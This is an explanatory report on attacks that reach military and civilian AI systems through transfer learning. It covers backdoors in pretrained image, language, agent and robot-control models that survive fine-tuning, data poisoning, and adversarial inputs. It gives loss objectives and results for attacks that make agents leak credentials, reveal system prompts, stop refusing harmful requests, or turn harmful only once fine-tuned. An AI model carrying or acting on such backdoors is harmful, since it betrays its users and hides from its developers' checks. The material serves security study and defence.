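# Transfer learning attacks on military AI and the defences against them

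## Transfer learning, military AI and the ways in for an attacker

Transfer learning is a machine learning method in which developers take a model trained on one task and use it as the starting point for another. The first model is the pretrained model (some papers call it the teacher, base or foundation model). Developers then train it further on their own data to produce the fine-tuned model, or student. Armed forces rely on this method because they have few labelled pictures of military targets, and because training a large model from scratch takes more data, computing power and money than most projects have.

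Transfer learning creates security risks. A military model built this way starts with millions of parameters that outsiders computed from data that outsiders collected, and an adversary can often download the same pretrained model. An attack can come through that pretrained model, the military data that developers use to adapt it, or the images that the finished system receives in use.

### From a public model to a specialised one

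A neural network for classifying images processes a picture in layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. Together, these layers reduce the picture to a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into one score per class. All the layers before the last one make up the feature extractor. If x is the picture, g the feature extractor and h the last layer, the model computes h(g(x)).

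ResNet-50, a widely used public image network, has about 25 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and its extractor produces 2,048 features. The usual public version sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 categories. A developer who wants to recognise five kinds of vehicle replaces the last layer with one that has five outputs. The new layer has 2,048 × 5 weights and 5 offsets, for a total of 10,245 parameters. A couple of thousand labelled pictures can train that layer reasonably well, but they are very unlikely to be enough to train all 25 million parameters from random starting values.

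The developer then has to decide how much of the inherited network to change. The quickest option is to freeze the feature extractor and train only the new last layer, but the features then remain those that suited everyday photographs. The developer can instead fine-tune every layer, usually in small steps so that training on a few thousand new pictures does not erase what the network learned from a million old ones. Many projects freeze only the early layers.

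With large language models, developers often train a small adapter instead. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large table of weights W unchanged, learns two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product to W, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a width of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of that. The developer can ship the adapter separately or merge it permanently into W. *gpt-oss-20b-commit (MLX, MXFP4)*, posted by the hobbyist dzdave on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, describes merging an adapter into an OpenAI language model to make it write notes on software changes. Anyone can publish a modified model like this, and people who download it must rely mostly on the uploader's description of what the extra training contained.

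These choices affect security. If the extractor stays frozen, anything in its layers carries over to the finished system unchanged, and anyone with the public copy can compute exactly the same features. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, but it starts from the public values, so researchers have to measure how much of an attack survives.

### Why armed forces build on public models

The shortage of military pictures shows in figures from a European consortium that includes the Dutch research organisation TNO and the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested public object detectors on military footage that only the consortium's partners can use. The selected footage had 3,316 frames with 10,683 labelled people and vehicles. MS COCO, the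 civilian collection on which developers had pretrained most of the detectors, has 328,000 images and 2.5 million labels.

The team tested whether good public models had made military training data unnecessary. It ran eight families of detector on the footage, once as downloaded and once after fine-tuning on VisDrone, a civilian set of drone pictures from Chinese cities and suburbs. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. A detection counts if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. For a mid-sized version of one detector, RT-DETR, fine-tuning raised the score on aerial footage from 17.5 to 27.1 and lowered it on ground footage from 26.9 to 18.9. No model reached 10 on a stricter form of the score for small objects seen from the air. All the aerial footage came from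 one site in France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effect of viewpoint is hard to separate from that of place. Still, Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military data remains crucial, and the low absolute scores support this.

So an army needs its own images but has few of them, and pretraining helps it get better results from those few. In *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a civilian study, detectors pretrained on automatically labelled aerial images and then fine-tuned on 50 to 100 hand-labelled ones did substantially better than detectors trained on the hand-labelled images alone.

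Ukraine is the exception in having abundant combat data, but it still builds on public models. In March 2026 its defence minister spoke of millions of annotated images from combat flights and offered allies a platform for training models on them, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reported in June that a dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users had gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage. Yet most of the algorithms that steer Ukrainian drones through their final approach are built on free open-source models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Starting with these models let developers skip some of the most expensive and slowest parts of the work. They then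 retrained the models on classified combat data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone.

The Breaking Defense article draws on *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The study estimates that around 70 to 80 per cent of strikes succeed with autonomous navigation, against 10 to 20 per cent without it. These estimates come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have a stake in the result. Few AI-enhanced drones were in service at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, out of nearly two million drones.

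Language models follow the same pattern. In August 2026 EdgeRunner AI and the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model fine-tuned on Army data and designed to run on machines with no outside connection. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* explains that the developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so users can inspect, modify and run it themselves. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports the company's figure of up to 37 per cent fewer errors, on tests that the partners wrote themselves. EdgeRunner built another of its military models from gpt-oss-20b. The licence described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* allows anyone, including opposing armed forces, to use, modify and deploy that model.

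More people may start fine-tuning models. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* wants soldiers as well as model developers to be able to do it. That would help units adapt to local conditions, but it would also increase the number of places where someone chooses a parent model and decides which data to trust.

### An invented example: the vehicle classifier

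Suppose an army wants software to identify the vehicles in pictures from its reconnaissance drones. Its engineers download a public image model, replace the last layer and fine-tune the network on 2,000 labelled pictures, 400 each of tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery pieces, trucks and civilian cars. The network correctly labels 460 of 500 new, unmanipulated pictures, so its clean accuracy is 92 per cent. An analyst sees the label beside each picture and decides what to look at next.

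Although the army is imaginary, it uses ordinary engineering. *Two-Stage Swarm Intelligence Ensemble Deep Transfer Learning (SI-EDTL) for Vehicle Detection* (2025) describes a civilian system that combines three public image networks, including ResNet-50, with newly trained classifiers to label parts of drone images as car, van, truck, bus or background.

An adversary's crudest aim could be to make the army's classifier so unreliable that analysts stop using it. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) add the aims of slowing a system down and flooding its operators with false alarms. A more selective adversary would want the classifier to make one particular mistake, such as labelling tanks as civilian cars, with no other noticeable change.

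Researchers score such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the adversary manipulates 100 pictures of tanks and the classifier calls 90 of them cars, the rate is 90 per cent. Researchers also need a baseline, because the classifier might have mistaken 3 of those 100 tanks for cars without the manipulation. They should report clean accuracy too, because if an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time but leaves clean accuracy at 92 per cent, the model would still pass the engineers' test on ordinary pictures.

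### Three ways in and the access each needs

The adversary tampers with the **public pretrained model** before the army downloads it. The usual aim is to plant a backdoor (also called a trojan), hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A trigger can be a pattern, an object, a phrase or some other condition in the input. In the example, it might be a shape painted on a vehicle's roof. The model would then label tanks with the shape as cars but still label other tanks correctly.

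The attacker can do this without access to the army's network or its 2,000 pictures. They have to put the altered model where the engineers will find it, by publishing it or by breaking into the account of somebody who does, and the engineers then have to choose it. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Federated and Transfer Learning*, Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022) point out that sharing platforms hold many variants of the same network under weak rules, and that nobody can tell a damaged copy from an improved one by reading its weights. They also assume that the attacker can query the finished student, which is less likely when the student sits inside a military system. The army's last layer does not exist yet when the attacker alters the model, so the attacker cannot simply assign the label "car" to the trigger and has to work through the features instead.

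**The training data.** Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Smith and Ingram describe two forms. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels on otherwise unaltered examples. In the other form, the attacker adds examples that carry a trigger, as in a well-known experiment where a yellow square on a stop sign made a model classify the sign as a speed limit. Poisoning is therefore one method of creating a backdoor.

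Here the adversary needs to reach the pictures or the labels, through a contractor, an insider or a public source from which the army collects. Small datasets make this easier in one respect, since 20 doctored pictures are 1 per cent of the army's 2,000. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in images later used to train a targeting system. In Ukraine, such pictures might come in through volunteers who, according to Breaking Defense, comb Telegram for photographs and videos of Russian vehicles and label much of the data to government standards. Companies then train their models on government computers to keep the data from leaking, but this would not by itself stop a doctored photograph that arrived from outside.

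The two routes overlap when an attacker poisons the data used for pretraining. Seven of the eight detector families that Liezenga and colleagues tested were pretrained on MS COCO, so an attacker who managed to poison such a popular dataset could affect many pretrained models at once.

An attacker can change what the camera records while the system is in operation, without touching the model or its training. An adversarial input is one altered so that an otherwise sound model gets it wrong. The attacker finds an error the model already makes, whereas a trigger relies on a weakness planted beforehand.

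An enemy army controls how its own vehicles look, so it has the physical access it needs, but it may not know the model. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Transfer learning allows a case between the two, in which the attacker knows the parent model completely without knowing the fine-tuned model at all. Hallaji and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this, in which the attacker searches for small changes to a picture of a tank that give it nearly the same features as a picture of a car. If the feature extractor is frozen, equal features produce equal outputs whatever the last layer h does, because h receives the same numbers for both pictures. The attacker therefore doesn't need to see the last layer. The survey also reports that inputs made using only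 the pretrained model have fooled models whose developers fine-tuned every layer, even though equal features in the pretrained model no longer guarantee equal outputs in that case.

Hiding the finished model therefore gives only limited protection. Ukraine encrypts the guidance software on its drones so that Russian forces cannot easily copy it from captured ones. Encryption conceals the fine-tuned parameters, but an adversary who can identify the public parent model can still download it.

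The threat from these attacks may be smaller than it appears. Smith and Ingram note that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world, and that an ordinary intrusion is often more practical for an attacker who already has access to the system. An attacker who controls the army's training server does not need a subtle backdoor, since they can replace the whole model. Transfer learning matters most for attackers without that access, and none of the accounts of Ukrainian or American systems above reports that such an attacker has succeeded.

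### Transfer learning attacks and "transfer attacks"

An attack through transfer learning works because the victim built a model from a pretrained one that the attacker tampered with or studied. It is often confused with a "transfer attack", in which the attacker makes an adversarial input on one model and uses it to fool another. The two models need not be related, because the attack relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial inputs to work on models they were not designed for.

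If the army had trained its vehicle classifier from scratch on its own pictures, a backdoor in a public model could not affect it. A transfer attack still might work, if the adversary trained its own vehicle classifier and found a paint pattern that fooled both. Some transfer attacks are also attacks through transfer learning. In these, the adversary uses the public model to prepare an input for the army's fine-tuned version, relying on the similarity between the two models.

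In this literature, "transfer" can also mean taking a pattern designed on a computer into the physical world, as in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026). The detector attacked in that paper was also a product of transfer learning. It was pretrained on MS COCO and fine-tuned on more than 25,000 overhead images.

### The defences

Adversarial training puts adversarial inputs, with their correct labels, into the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Anomaly detection flags training examples, inputs or internal activations that differ from what is normal. Model verification means checking a model before use, and people use the term for three different jobs:

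- inspecting the model for backdoors, by examining its parameters or its behaviour;
- proving a property mathematically, for instance that no change in brightness below a stated limit can turn a given picture of a tank into "car";
- confirming the model's origin and integrity, that is, who made the file and whether anyone has altered it since.

A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures or checksums for pretrained models and, separately, a search for embedded backdoors. If the publisher of the army's parent model had unknowingly trained it on poisoned pictures, the file's signature would be valid even though the model contained a backdoor. Bans on models from certain countries have the same limitation because they are based only on origin. A proof about brightness would not cover a shape painted on the roof.

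## Backdoors in a pretrained model that survive fine-tuning

An attacker who plants a backdoor in the army's parent model has to train it for two jobs. The model must handle ordinary pictures well, because otherwise nobody would choose it, and it must give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. For a classifier, the loss on one picture is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The attacker computes one loss on clean examples with their true labels and another on triggered examples with the label the attacker wants, and then minimises the weighted sum:

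L = L_clean + λ × L_backdoor

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of loss for models that control robots. The backdoor loss is multiplied by a weight, λ, and added to the clean loss. If the clean loss is 0.20, the backdoor loss is 1.50 and λ is 0.1, the backdoor contributes 0.15 to a total of 0.35. With λ at 2, it contributes 3.00 to a total of 3.20, so training will mostly teach the model to respond to the trigger, and clean accuracy will suffer.

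Changing the share of triggered examples in the training set has much the same effect. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) varied this share for a classifier of handwritten digits. As the share rose, the model gave triggered pictures the attacker's chosen label more often, but it also made more errors on clean pictures. The attack already worked at a share of 10 per cent.

This objective only describes the model as the attacker releases it. The army then fine-tunes the model on pictures that the attacker has never seen and that don't contain the trigger.

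### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, playing both the attacker and the victim. As the attacker, they trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. In some versions, the trigger made the detector classify more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. In others, it was meant to make the detector assign each sign to a random wrong class. With a yellow square as the trigger, a detector of this second kind classified only 1.3 per cent of triggered signs correctly, against 86.4 per cent of clean ones.

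Acting as the victim, the researchers adapted a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers as the feature extractor and retrained the three layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. For comparison, they did the same with an American network that had no backdoor. They also made stronger versions of the backdoor by scaling up the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger.

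| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on triggered signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored network, weights × 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored network, weights × 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The backdoor survived in a weakened form. The backdoored Swedish network was slightly more accurate than the backdoor-free one on clean signs, so an accuracy test would have raised no suspicion. On triggered signs its accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the backdoor-free network. The average drop of 25 per cent in the paper's abstract refers to the version with weights multiplied by 20, which scored 25.1 points below the backdoor-free network on triggered signs. That version was also 4.4 points worse on clean signs, which a careful developer might notice.

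Certain neurons in the last convolutional layer of the American network responded only to the trigger, and they still did so in the Swedish network. The new layers after them were trained without any triggered pictures, so they had not learned to process this signal, and it seems simply to have disrupted them.

So the trigger made the new model less accurate, but the attacker couldn't control which wrong class it output. Even with the sticker in place, the ordinary backdoored version classified most signs correctly. In the army's case, a shape on the roof would make the classifier less reliable on tanks but would not make it label them "civilian car". That might be enough to make analysts distrust the system, but not to hide a column of tanks from them.

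### Aiming at the features

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers looked for ways to regain control by training the feature extractor g itself. In a latent backdoor attack, the attacker guesses a class that the victim will probably use, such as civilian cars, and collects pictures of it. Let c be the average of those pictures' features and x′ a picture carrying the trigger. The attacker replaces the backdoor loss with the squared distance between g(x′) and c, so that training pulls the features of any picture with the trigger towards those of a car.

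In a simplified extractor with only two features, tanks lie around (1, 4) and cars around (5, 1), and the trigger moves a tank to (4.8, 1.2). Its squared distance is then 0.08 from the cars and 22.28 from the other tanks. Almost any last layer that separates tanks from cars will classify this tank as a car, so the attack can work even though the attacker has never seen the army's last layer. The released model doesn't need a class for cars, so the backdoor can be inactive until the victim adds one.

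A model-reuse attack also alters the feature extractor, but it makes particular inputs, which the attacker picks in advance, produce the features of the wrong class without a trigger. This suits an attacker who knows exactly which picture the system should misread. That picture is harder to predict for a vehicle that a drone may photograph from any side.

Both attacks work best if the victim freezes the extractor. The view in 2020 reviews of the field was therefore that fine-tuning the whole network would remove most of a backdoor, and this idea lasted. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2022 paper, *Fine-tuning is all you need to mitigate backdoor attacks*, among work on clean fine-tuning as a remedy that needs few resources.

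### What one step of clean training does to a backdoor

Training on clean data affects a backdoor, even though the data never contain the trigger, because the same parameters produce both the model's normal behaviour and the backdoor behaviour. Changing them to improve the first also alters the second.

Zhan and colleagues put this into a first-order estimate. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves every parameter a small step against the clean gradient. If η is the step size, then after one step

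new L_backdoor ≈ old L_backdoor − η × (G_clean · G_backdoor)

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. Suppose a model has two parameters, a step size of 0.1 and a backdoor loss of 0.50, so it gives the attacker's answer a probability of 61 per cent. If the backdoor gradient is (3, 1), the outcome depends on the clean gradient.

| Clean gradient | Inner product | Backdoor loss after the step | Probability of the attacker's answer |
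|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 74% |
| (1, −3) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| (−1, 1) | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | 50% |

If the product is positive, the developer strengthens the backdoor while teaching the model something harmless. If it is zero, the backdoor is unchanged to a first approximation, and if it is negative, the backdoor weakens. In the three backdoored language models that Zhan and colleagues examined, the clean gradient pointed slightly against the backdoor, so the estimate predicts that fine-tuning will weaken it.

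A backdoor's survival also depends on how strong it is when the attacker releases the model. If the backdoor loss is close to zero at that point, many fine-tuning steps can weaken the backdoor before the model stops giving the attacker's answer. Zhan and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to variants of one backdoored model that differed in starting strength but had about the same gradient alignment. The weakest kept an attack success rate of 23 per cent and the strongest up to 95 per cent. When they held strength roughly constant and varied the alignment, survival generally rose with alignment, though not at every point.

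The estimate holds for one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, during which both gradients change. Zhan and colleagues also measured alignment on the same data they then used for fine-tuning. A real attacker would not have that data and would have to guess the direction of the victim's training from similar data.

### Language models that keep their backdoors

In the P-Trojan attack, the attacker uses this guess to choose the trigger. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for a string of 3 to 15 tokens (words or word fragments) whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of a clean task. They then trained the backdoor into the model with that trigger. The clean task was to label sentences as positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer.

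The team tested three small language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA3.2 with 1 billion. It fine-tuned each backdoored model twice, as a user might, first on clean examples of the same sentiment task and then on programming and mathematics problems. P-Trojan kept an attack success rate of 99 to 100 per cent through both rounds. On LLaMA3.2, the success rate of an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens fell from 87 per cent to 4 after the first round. On the larger Qwen model, it started at only 46 per cent and fell to zero. In the smallest model, the cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger, whose success rate fell from 100 per cent to 70, and 0.60 for P-Trojan, whose success rate did not fall.

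The near-perfect scores depend on what data the user trains on. In the second round, Cui and colleagues mixed some of the old sentiment data back in, a common way to stop a model forgetting an earlier task. When they left those data out, the larger Qwen model's attack success rate fell to 67 per cent, and its accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 88 to 81 per cent. The backdoor depends on the clean task, so a user who preserves the model's performance on that task also preserves the backdoor. This is consistent with the mathematics in the paper, which limits the backdoor loss after fine-tuning only if the clean loss has not risen.

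P-Trojan also had side effects. After both rounds, the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41 per cent of the mathematics problems, against 59 per cent for a model without a backdoor. Someone with a clean model for comparison could have seen that something was wrong.

A backdoor can partly survive fine-tuning even if the attacker did not design it to. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as the trigger. Once a prompt passed a set number of tokens, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it before the user types anything. They planted this behaviour with programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. Attack success fell to about 40 per cent. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55 per cent, almost the same as the 91.68 per cent of a model that had started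 clean, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

This is a single test with one pair of tasks, but the trigger is unusual. Most triggers require somebody to put a phrase or an object where the system will encounter it, whereas this one depends on the length of the conversation, which grows in normal use. In a separate trial, before any further fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that tried to send the conversation to an outside address. It produced a correct leak in 1 per cent of trials with fewer than 500 tokens and in 75 per cent of those with 700 or more. Such a trigger could activate inside a closed military network that the attacker cannot access, although the attacker would still need a way to get the leaked text out.

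### Agents trained in two stages

In their own study, Zhan and colleagues used larger models and training closer to current practice. The models were software agents, language models that read code, run commands and repair faults. A particular comment in the code triggered the agent to issue a command to upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server.

The developer trained the model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 5,000 recorded examples of successful repairs over 3,000 updates. In reinforcement learning, it attempted 1,600 tasks and received rewards based on how well it did. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had none of the developer's data. The team tested an ordinary backdoor and a refined one called PersistBD, in which the attacker trains the backdoored model a little more before release to strengthen the backdoor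 and align its gradient with that of ordinary repair work.

| Model | Ordinary, after supervised fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning (%) | PersistBD, after supervised fine-tuning (%) | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

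All three ordinary backdoors started at 100 per cent, so supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop. The 2020 view was right about most of the effect, but an agent that leaks its passwords in 7 of 100 triggered cases is still a serious problem, and the refined backdoor worked much more often. Reinforcement learning removed almost nothing. Each figure rests on 100 test cases, so changes of one or two points between stages mean little. When the team put the trigger at the earliest possible place in the task, reinforcement learning raised two of the rates more clearly, from 6 to 12 per cent for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model and from 34 to 42 per cent for the refined one in the 7-billion-parameter model.

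The gradient account explains the gap between the two kinds of backdoor but not the differences between models. PersistBD turned the alignment from negative to positive in all three models. The largest model had the strongest backdoor and the best alignment by these measures, yet its backdoor survived half as often as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Zhan and colleagues also tested P-Trojan on the 7-billion-parameter agent, using an earlier data split in which the attacker's and the developer's examples partly overlapped. Its persistence after supervised fine-tuning was 52 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary backdoor and 80 per cent for PersistBD. So the persistence of 99 per cent or more that P-Trojan achieved on models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did not carry over to a larger model with a harder task. When the team applied PersistBD to the model with P-Trojan's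 trigger, persistence was 100 per cent.

The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 standard repair tasks before anyone tampered with it. With the ordinary backdoor in place it solved only 20, and the developer's own training did not restore the score. Anyone who ran the benchmark on the downloaded model and compared the result with the published score would have rejected it. This check would not have worked for the smaller models, because their clean versions solved none of the tasks.

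### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into a robot's movements. Developers pretrain them on large collections of demonstrations, and users fine-tune them for their own robots and tasks. The models in these studies worked with table-top objects, but armed forces would use the same method to build an autonomous machine for which they had little data.

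To build their attack, INFUSE, Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce the movements. They then planted the backdoor only in the parts that hardly changed and froze the rest. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug on the table.

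After users fine-tuned the models on clean data, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3 per cent on OpenVLA-7B and 85.9 per cent on π0.5 in one simulated benchmark, and 91.7 per cent on SpatialVLA-4B in another. BadVLA, an earlier attack that also uses physical objects as triggers, had rates of 31.7, 45.2 and 39.4 per cent in the same tests. On a real robot arm with three tasks, INFUSE's rate was 79.8 per cent and BadVLA's was 36.6 per cent. The BadVLA figures come from a rival team and were measured outside the conditions BadVLA was designed for. The team notes that BadVLA's designers assumed an attacker who could influence the user's fine-tuning.

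Zhou and colleagues define "attack success" as the share of its normal success that the robot loses when the trigger is in view, reduced if the robot also does worse without the trigger. When the task was to knock over a bottle and the mug was on the table, a clean model succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and the attacked model in 8 per cent, a loss of 82 per cent. Without the mug, the attacked model succeeded in 44 per cent and the clean model in 46. Multiplying 0.82 by 44/46 gives the reported 78.6 per cent. This score reflects the robot's failures at its task, but doesn't show whether it made the movement the attacker had trained into it. The evidence from the Swedish signs nine years earlier had the same limitation.

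On the real robot, even the clean model succeeded in only 29.3 per cent of attempts, averaged over the three tasks, so the trigger mostly made poor performance worse. The simulated results with OpenVLA-7B are more convincing, because the attacked model succeeded in 92 to 98 per cent of attempts without the trigger and in at most 5.4 per cent with it.

Zhou and colleagues claim that the backdoor withstands any fine-tuning by the user, but their tests are narrower. They found the stable parts of OpenVLA by fine-tuning it on the same four groups of simulated tasks that they later used to measure the backdoor's survival, so the attacker had a good idea of what the victim would do. An attack on a military user would need the same parts to stay stable during fine-tuning on tasks and sensors the attacker has not seen. This is plausible for the image-processing layers but untested.

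### A backdoor in a memory component

Some newer language models include a large table of learned values that the model looks up according to the words in the input, which gives an attacker another place to put a backdoor. At each point in the text, the model uses the context to calculate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the computation. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in this memory component without changing the rest of the network, called the backbone.

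Their objective adds two penalties to the weighted sum at the start of this section, one if the altered model's answers to clean inputs drift from the original's and one for large changes to the memory. In a small test model with 14.2 million parameters, the trigger worked in 96.6 per cent of cases, and clean accuracy was 99.6 per cent. When the team closed the gates, attack success dropped to 0.32 per cent or less, so the backdoor acted through the memory.

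The team then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-sized public model, by changing 0.019 per cent of its parameters. The trigger was meant to stop the model refusing harmful requests, and it did so for 47.8 per cent of the requests in one standard collection and 64.0 per cent in another. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9 per cent and zero.

These figures describe the model as the attacker releases it, before a user has trained it further, so they are comparable with the 100 per cent at which Zhan and colleagues' backdoors started, not with what remained after further training. The memory component still matters for persistence, because a developer who trains only an adapter on the backbone leaves the memory unchanged. However, the backbone would then send different signals to the gates, which could weaken the backdoor or leave it intact.

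### What decides survival

Zhou and colleagues tested the choice of layers most directly on OpenVLA-7B, by varying only where they planted the backdoor. After fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 95.3 per cent when INFUSE planted the backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2 per cent when it was spread over the whole model, and 10.8 per cent when it was in the parts that fine-tuning changes most. A developer can also create stable parts by freezing layers. When Cui and colleagues froze part of the larger Qwen model during the second round, P-Trojan's attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent, even though the model learned little about programming.

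This makes training only a new last layer, the quickest method of transfer learning, the riskiest one for the army's vehicle classifier. The risk is less certain with a LoRA adapter. The sum W + BA still contains the original table W, with anything planted in it, and the thin tables B and A would cancel a backdoor only by accident.

How much the parameters change also matters, and it probably accounts for part of the difference between the two stages of agent training, which Zhan and colleagues do not explain. Their reinforcement learning used a step size at most one hundredth of that in supervised fine-tuning and ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000, so it could change the parameters much less. Yet longer training did not remove the backdoor. When they gave the 7-billion-parameter agent another 3,100 updates on the same recorded repairs, the ordinary backdoor went from 20 per cent to 17, and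 a further 800 updates left it at 16. A likely reason is that a model which already fits its training examples has small clean gradients, which barely change the parameters.

Starting from the same point, at 17 per cent, the team trained the agent on 4,871 examples it had not seen before, and after 3,100 updates the rate was 2 per cent. This run was longer than the one that stopped at 16 per cent, and its examples recorded failed repairs rather than successful ones, so the use of unseen examples may not explain the whole difference. The result still suggests that training on more varied data erases a backdoor better than repeating the same data.

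The army has only 2,000 pictures, too few to provide much variety. The small fine-tuning steps that preserve the network's earlier learning also preserve anything an attacker put there. The engineers cannot check how much of a backdoor is left because they would not know which shape to paint on a roof to trigger it. Zhan and colleagues could track the backdoor's decline to 2 per cent because they had chosen the trigger themselves.

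## Pretrained models altered so that fine-tuning causes the harm

Some attackers alter pretrained models so that they behave normally on arrival, even when the trigger is in the picture, and the user's own fine-tuning brings out the harmful behaviour. With the backdoors described so far, army engineers who knew which shape to paint on the roof could paste it into a few test pictures as soon as they downloaded the model and see it label tanks as cars. The same test would not expose these altered models before fine-tuning.

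Testing a pretrained model on arrival does not catch this attack because the model does not behave harmfully until it is fine-tuned. Clean fine-tuning weakens most ordinary backdoors, but it activates this kind.

### Rehearsing the victim's training

The attacker rehearses the victim's fine-tuning in advance. They copy the model, fine-tune the copy on data of their own, measure whether the copy now does harm, and use the result to adjust the original. If θ stands for the parameters of the released model and F(θ) for the parameters after the rehearsed fine-tuning, the attacker minimises

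L = L_normal(θ) + λ × L_harm(F(θ))

The first term is small when the released model behaves like an unaltered one, and the second is small when the fine-tuned copy does what the attacker wants.

The gradient estimate in the previous section shows how this is possible. With a step size of 0.1 and an inner product of 2, each clean training step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.20. An attacker could release the model with a backdoor loss of 3.00, so that it gives the attacker's answer for only 5 per cent of triggered pictures. If the gradients stayed the same, 14 clean steps would lower the loss to 0.20 and raise that share to 82 per cent. Real gradients change during training, so attackers simulate many steps before release.

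### Language models that change when users train them

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to small language models in an attack called FAB. The attacker simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and doesn't need to know the user's data. The objective also rewards harm after random changes to the parameters, so that the attack depends less on the exact path of the user's training. The main version needs no trigger phrase because fine-tuning itself is the trigger.

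In one test, the harmful behaviour was inserting the word "McDonald" into answers. The table shows the share of answers that contained the word before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps on each of four datasets.

| User's fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Phi-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Programming | 11.3 | 47.2 |
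| Mathematics | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Medical questions | 48.3 | 43.8 |

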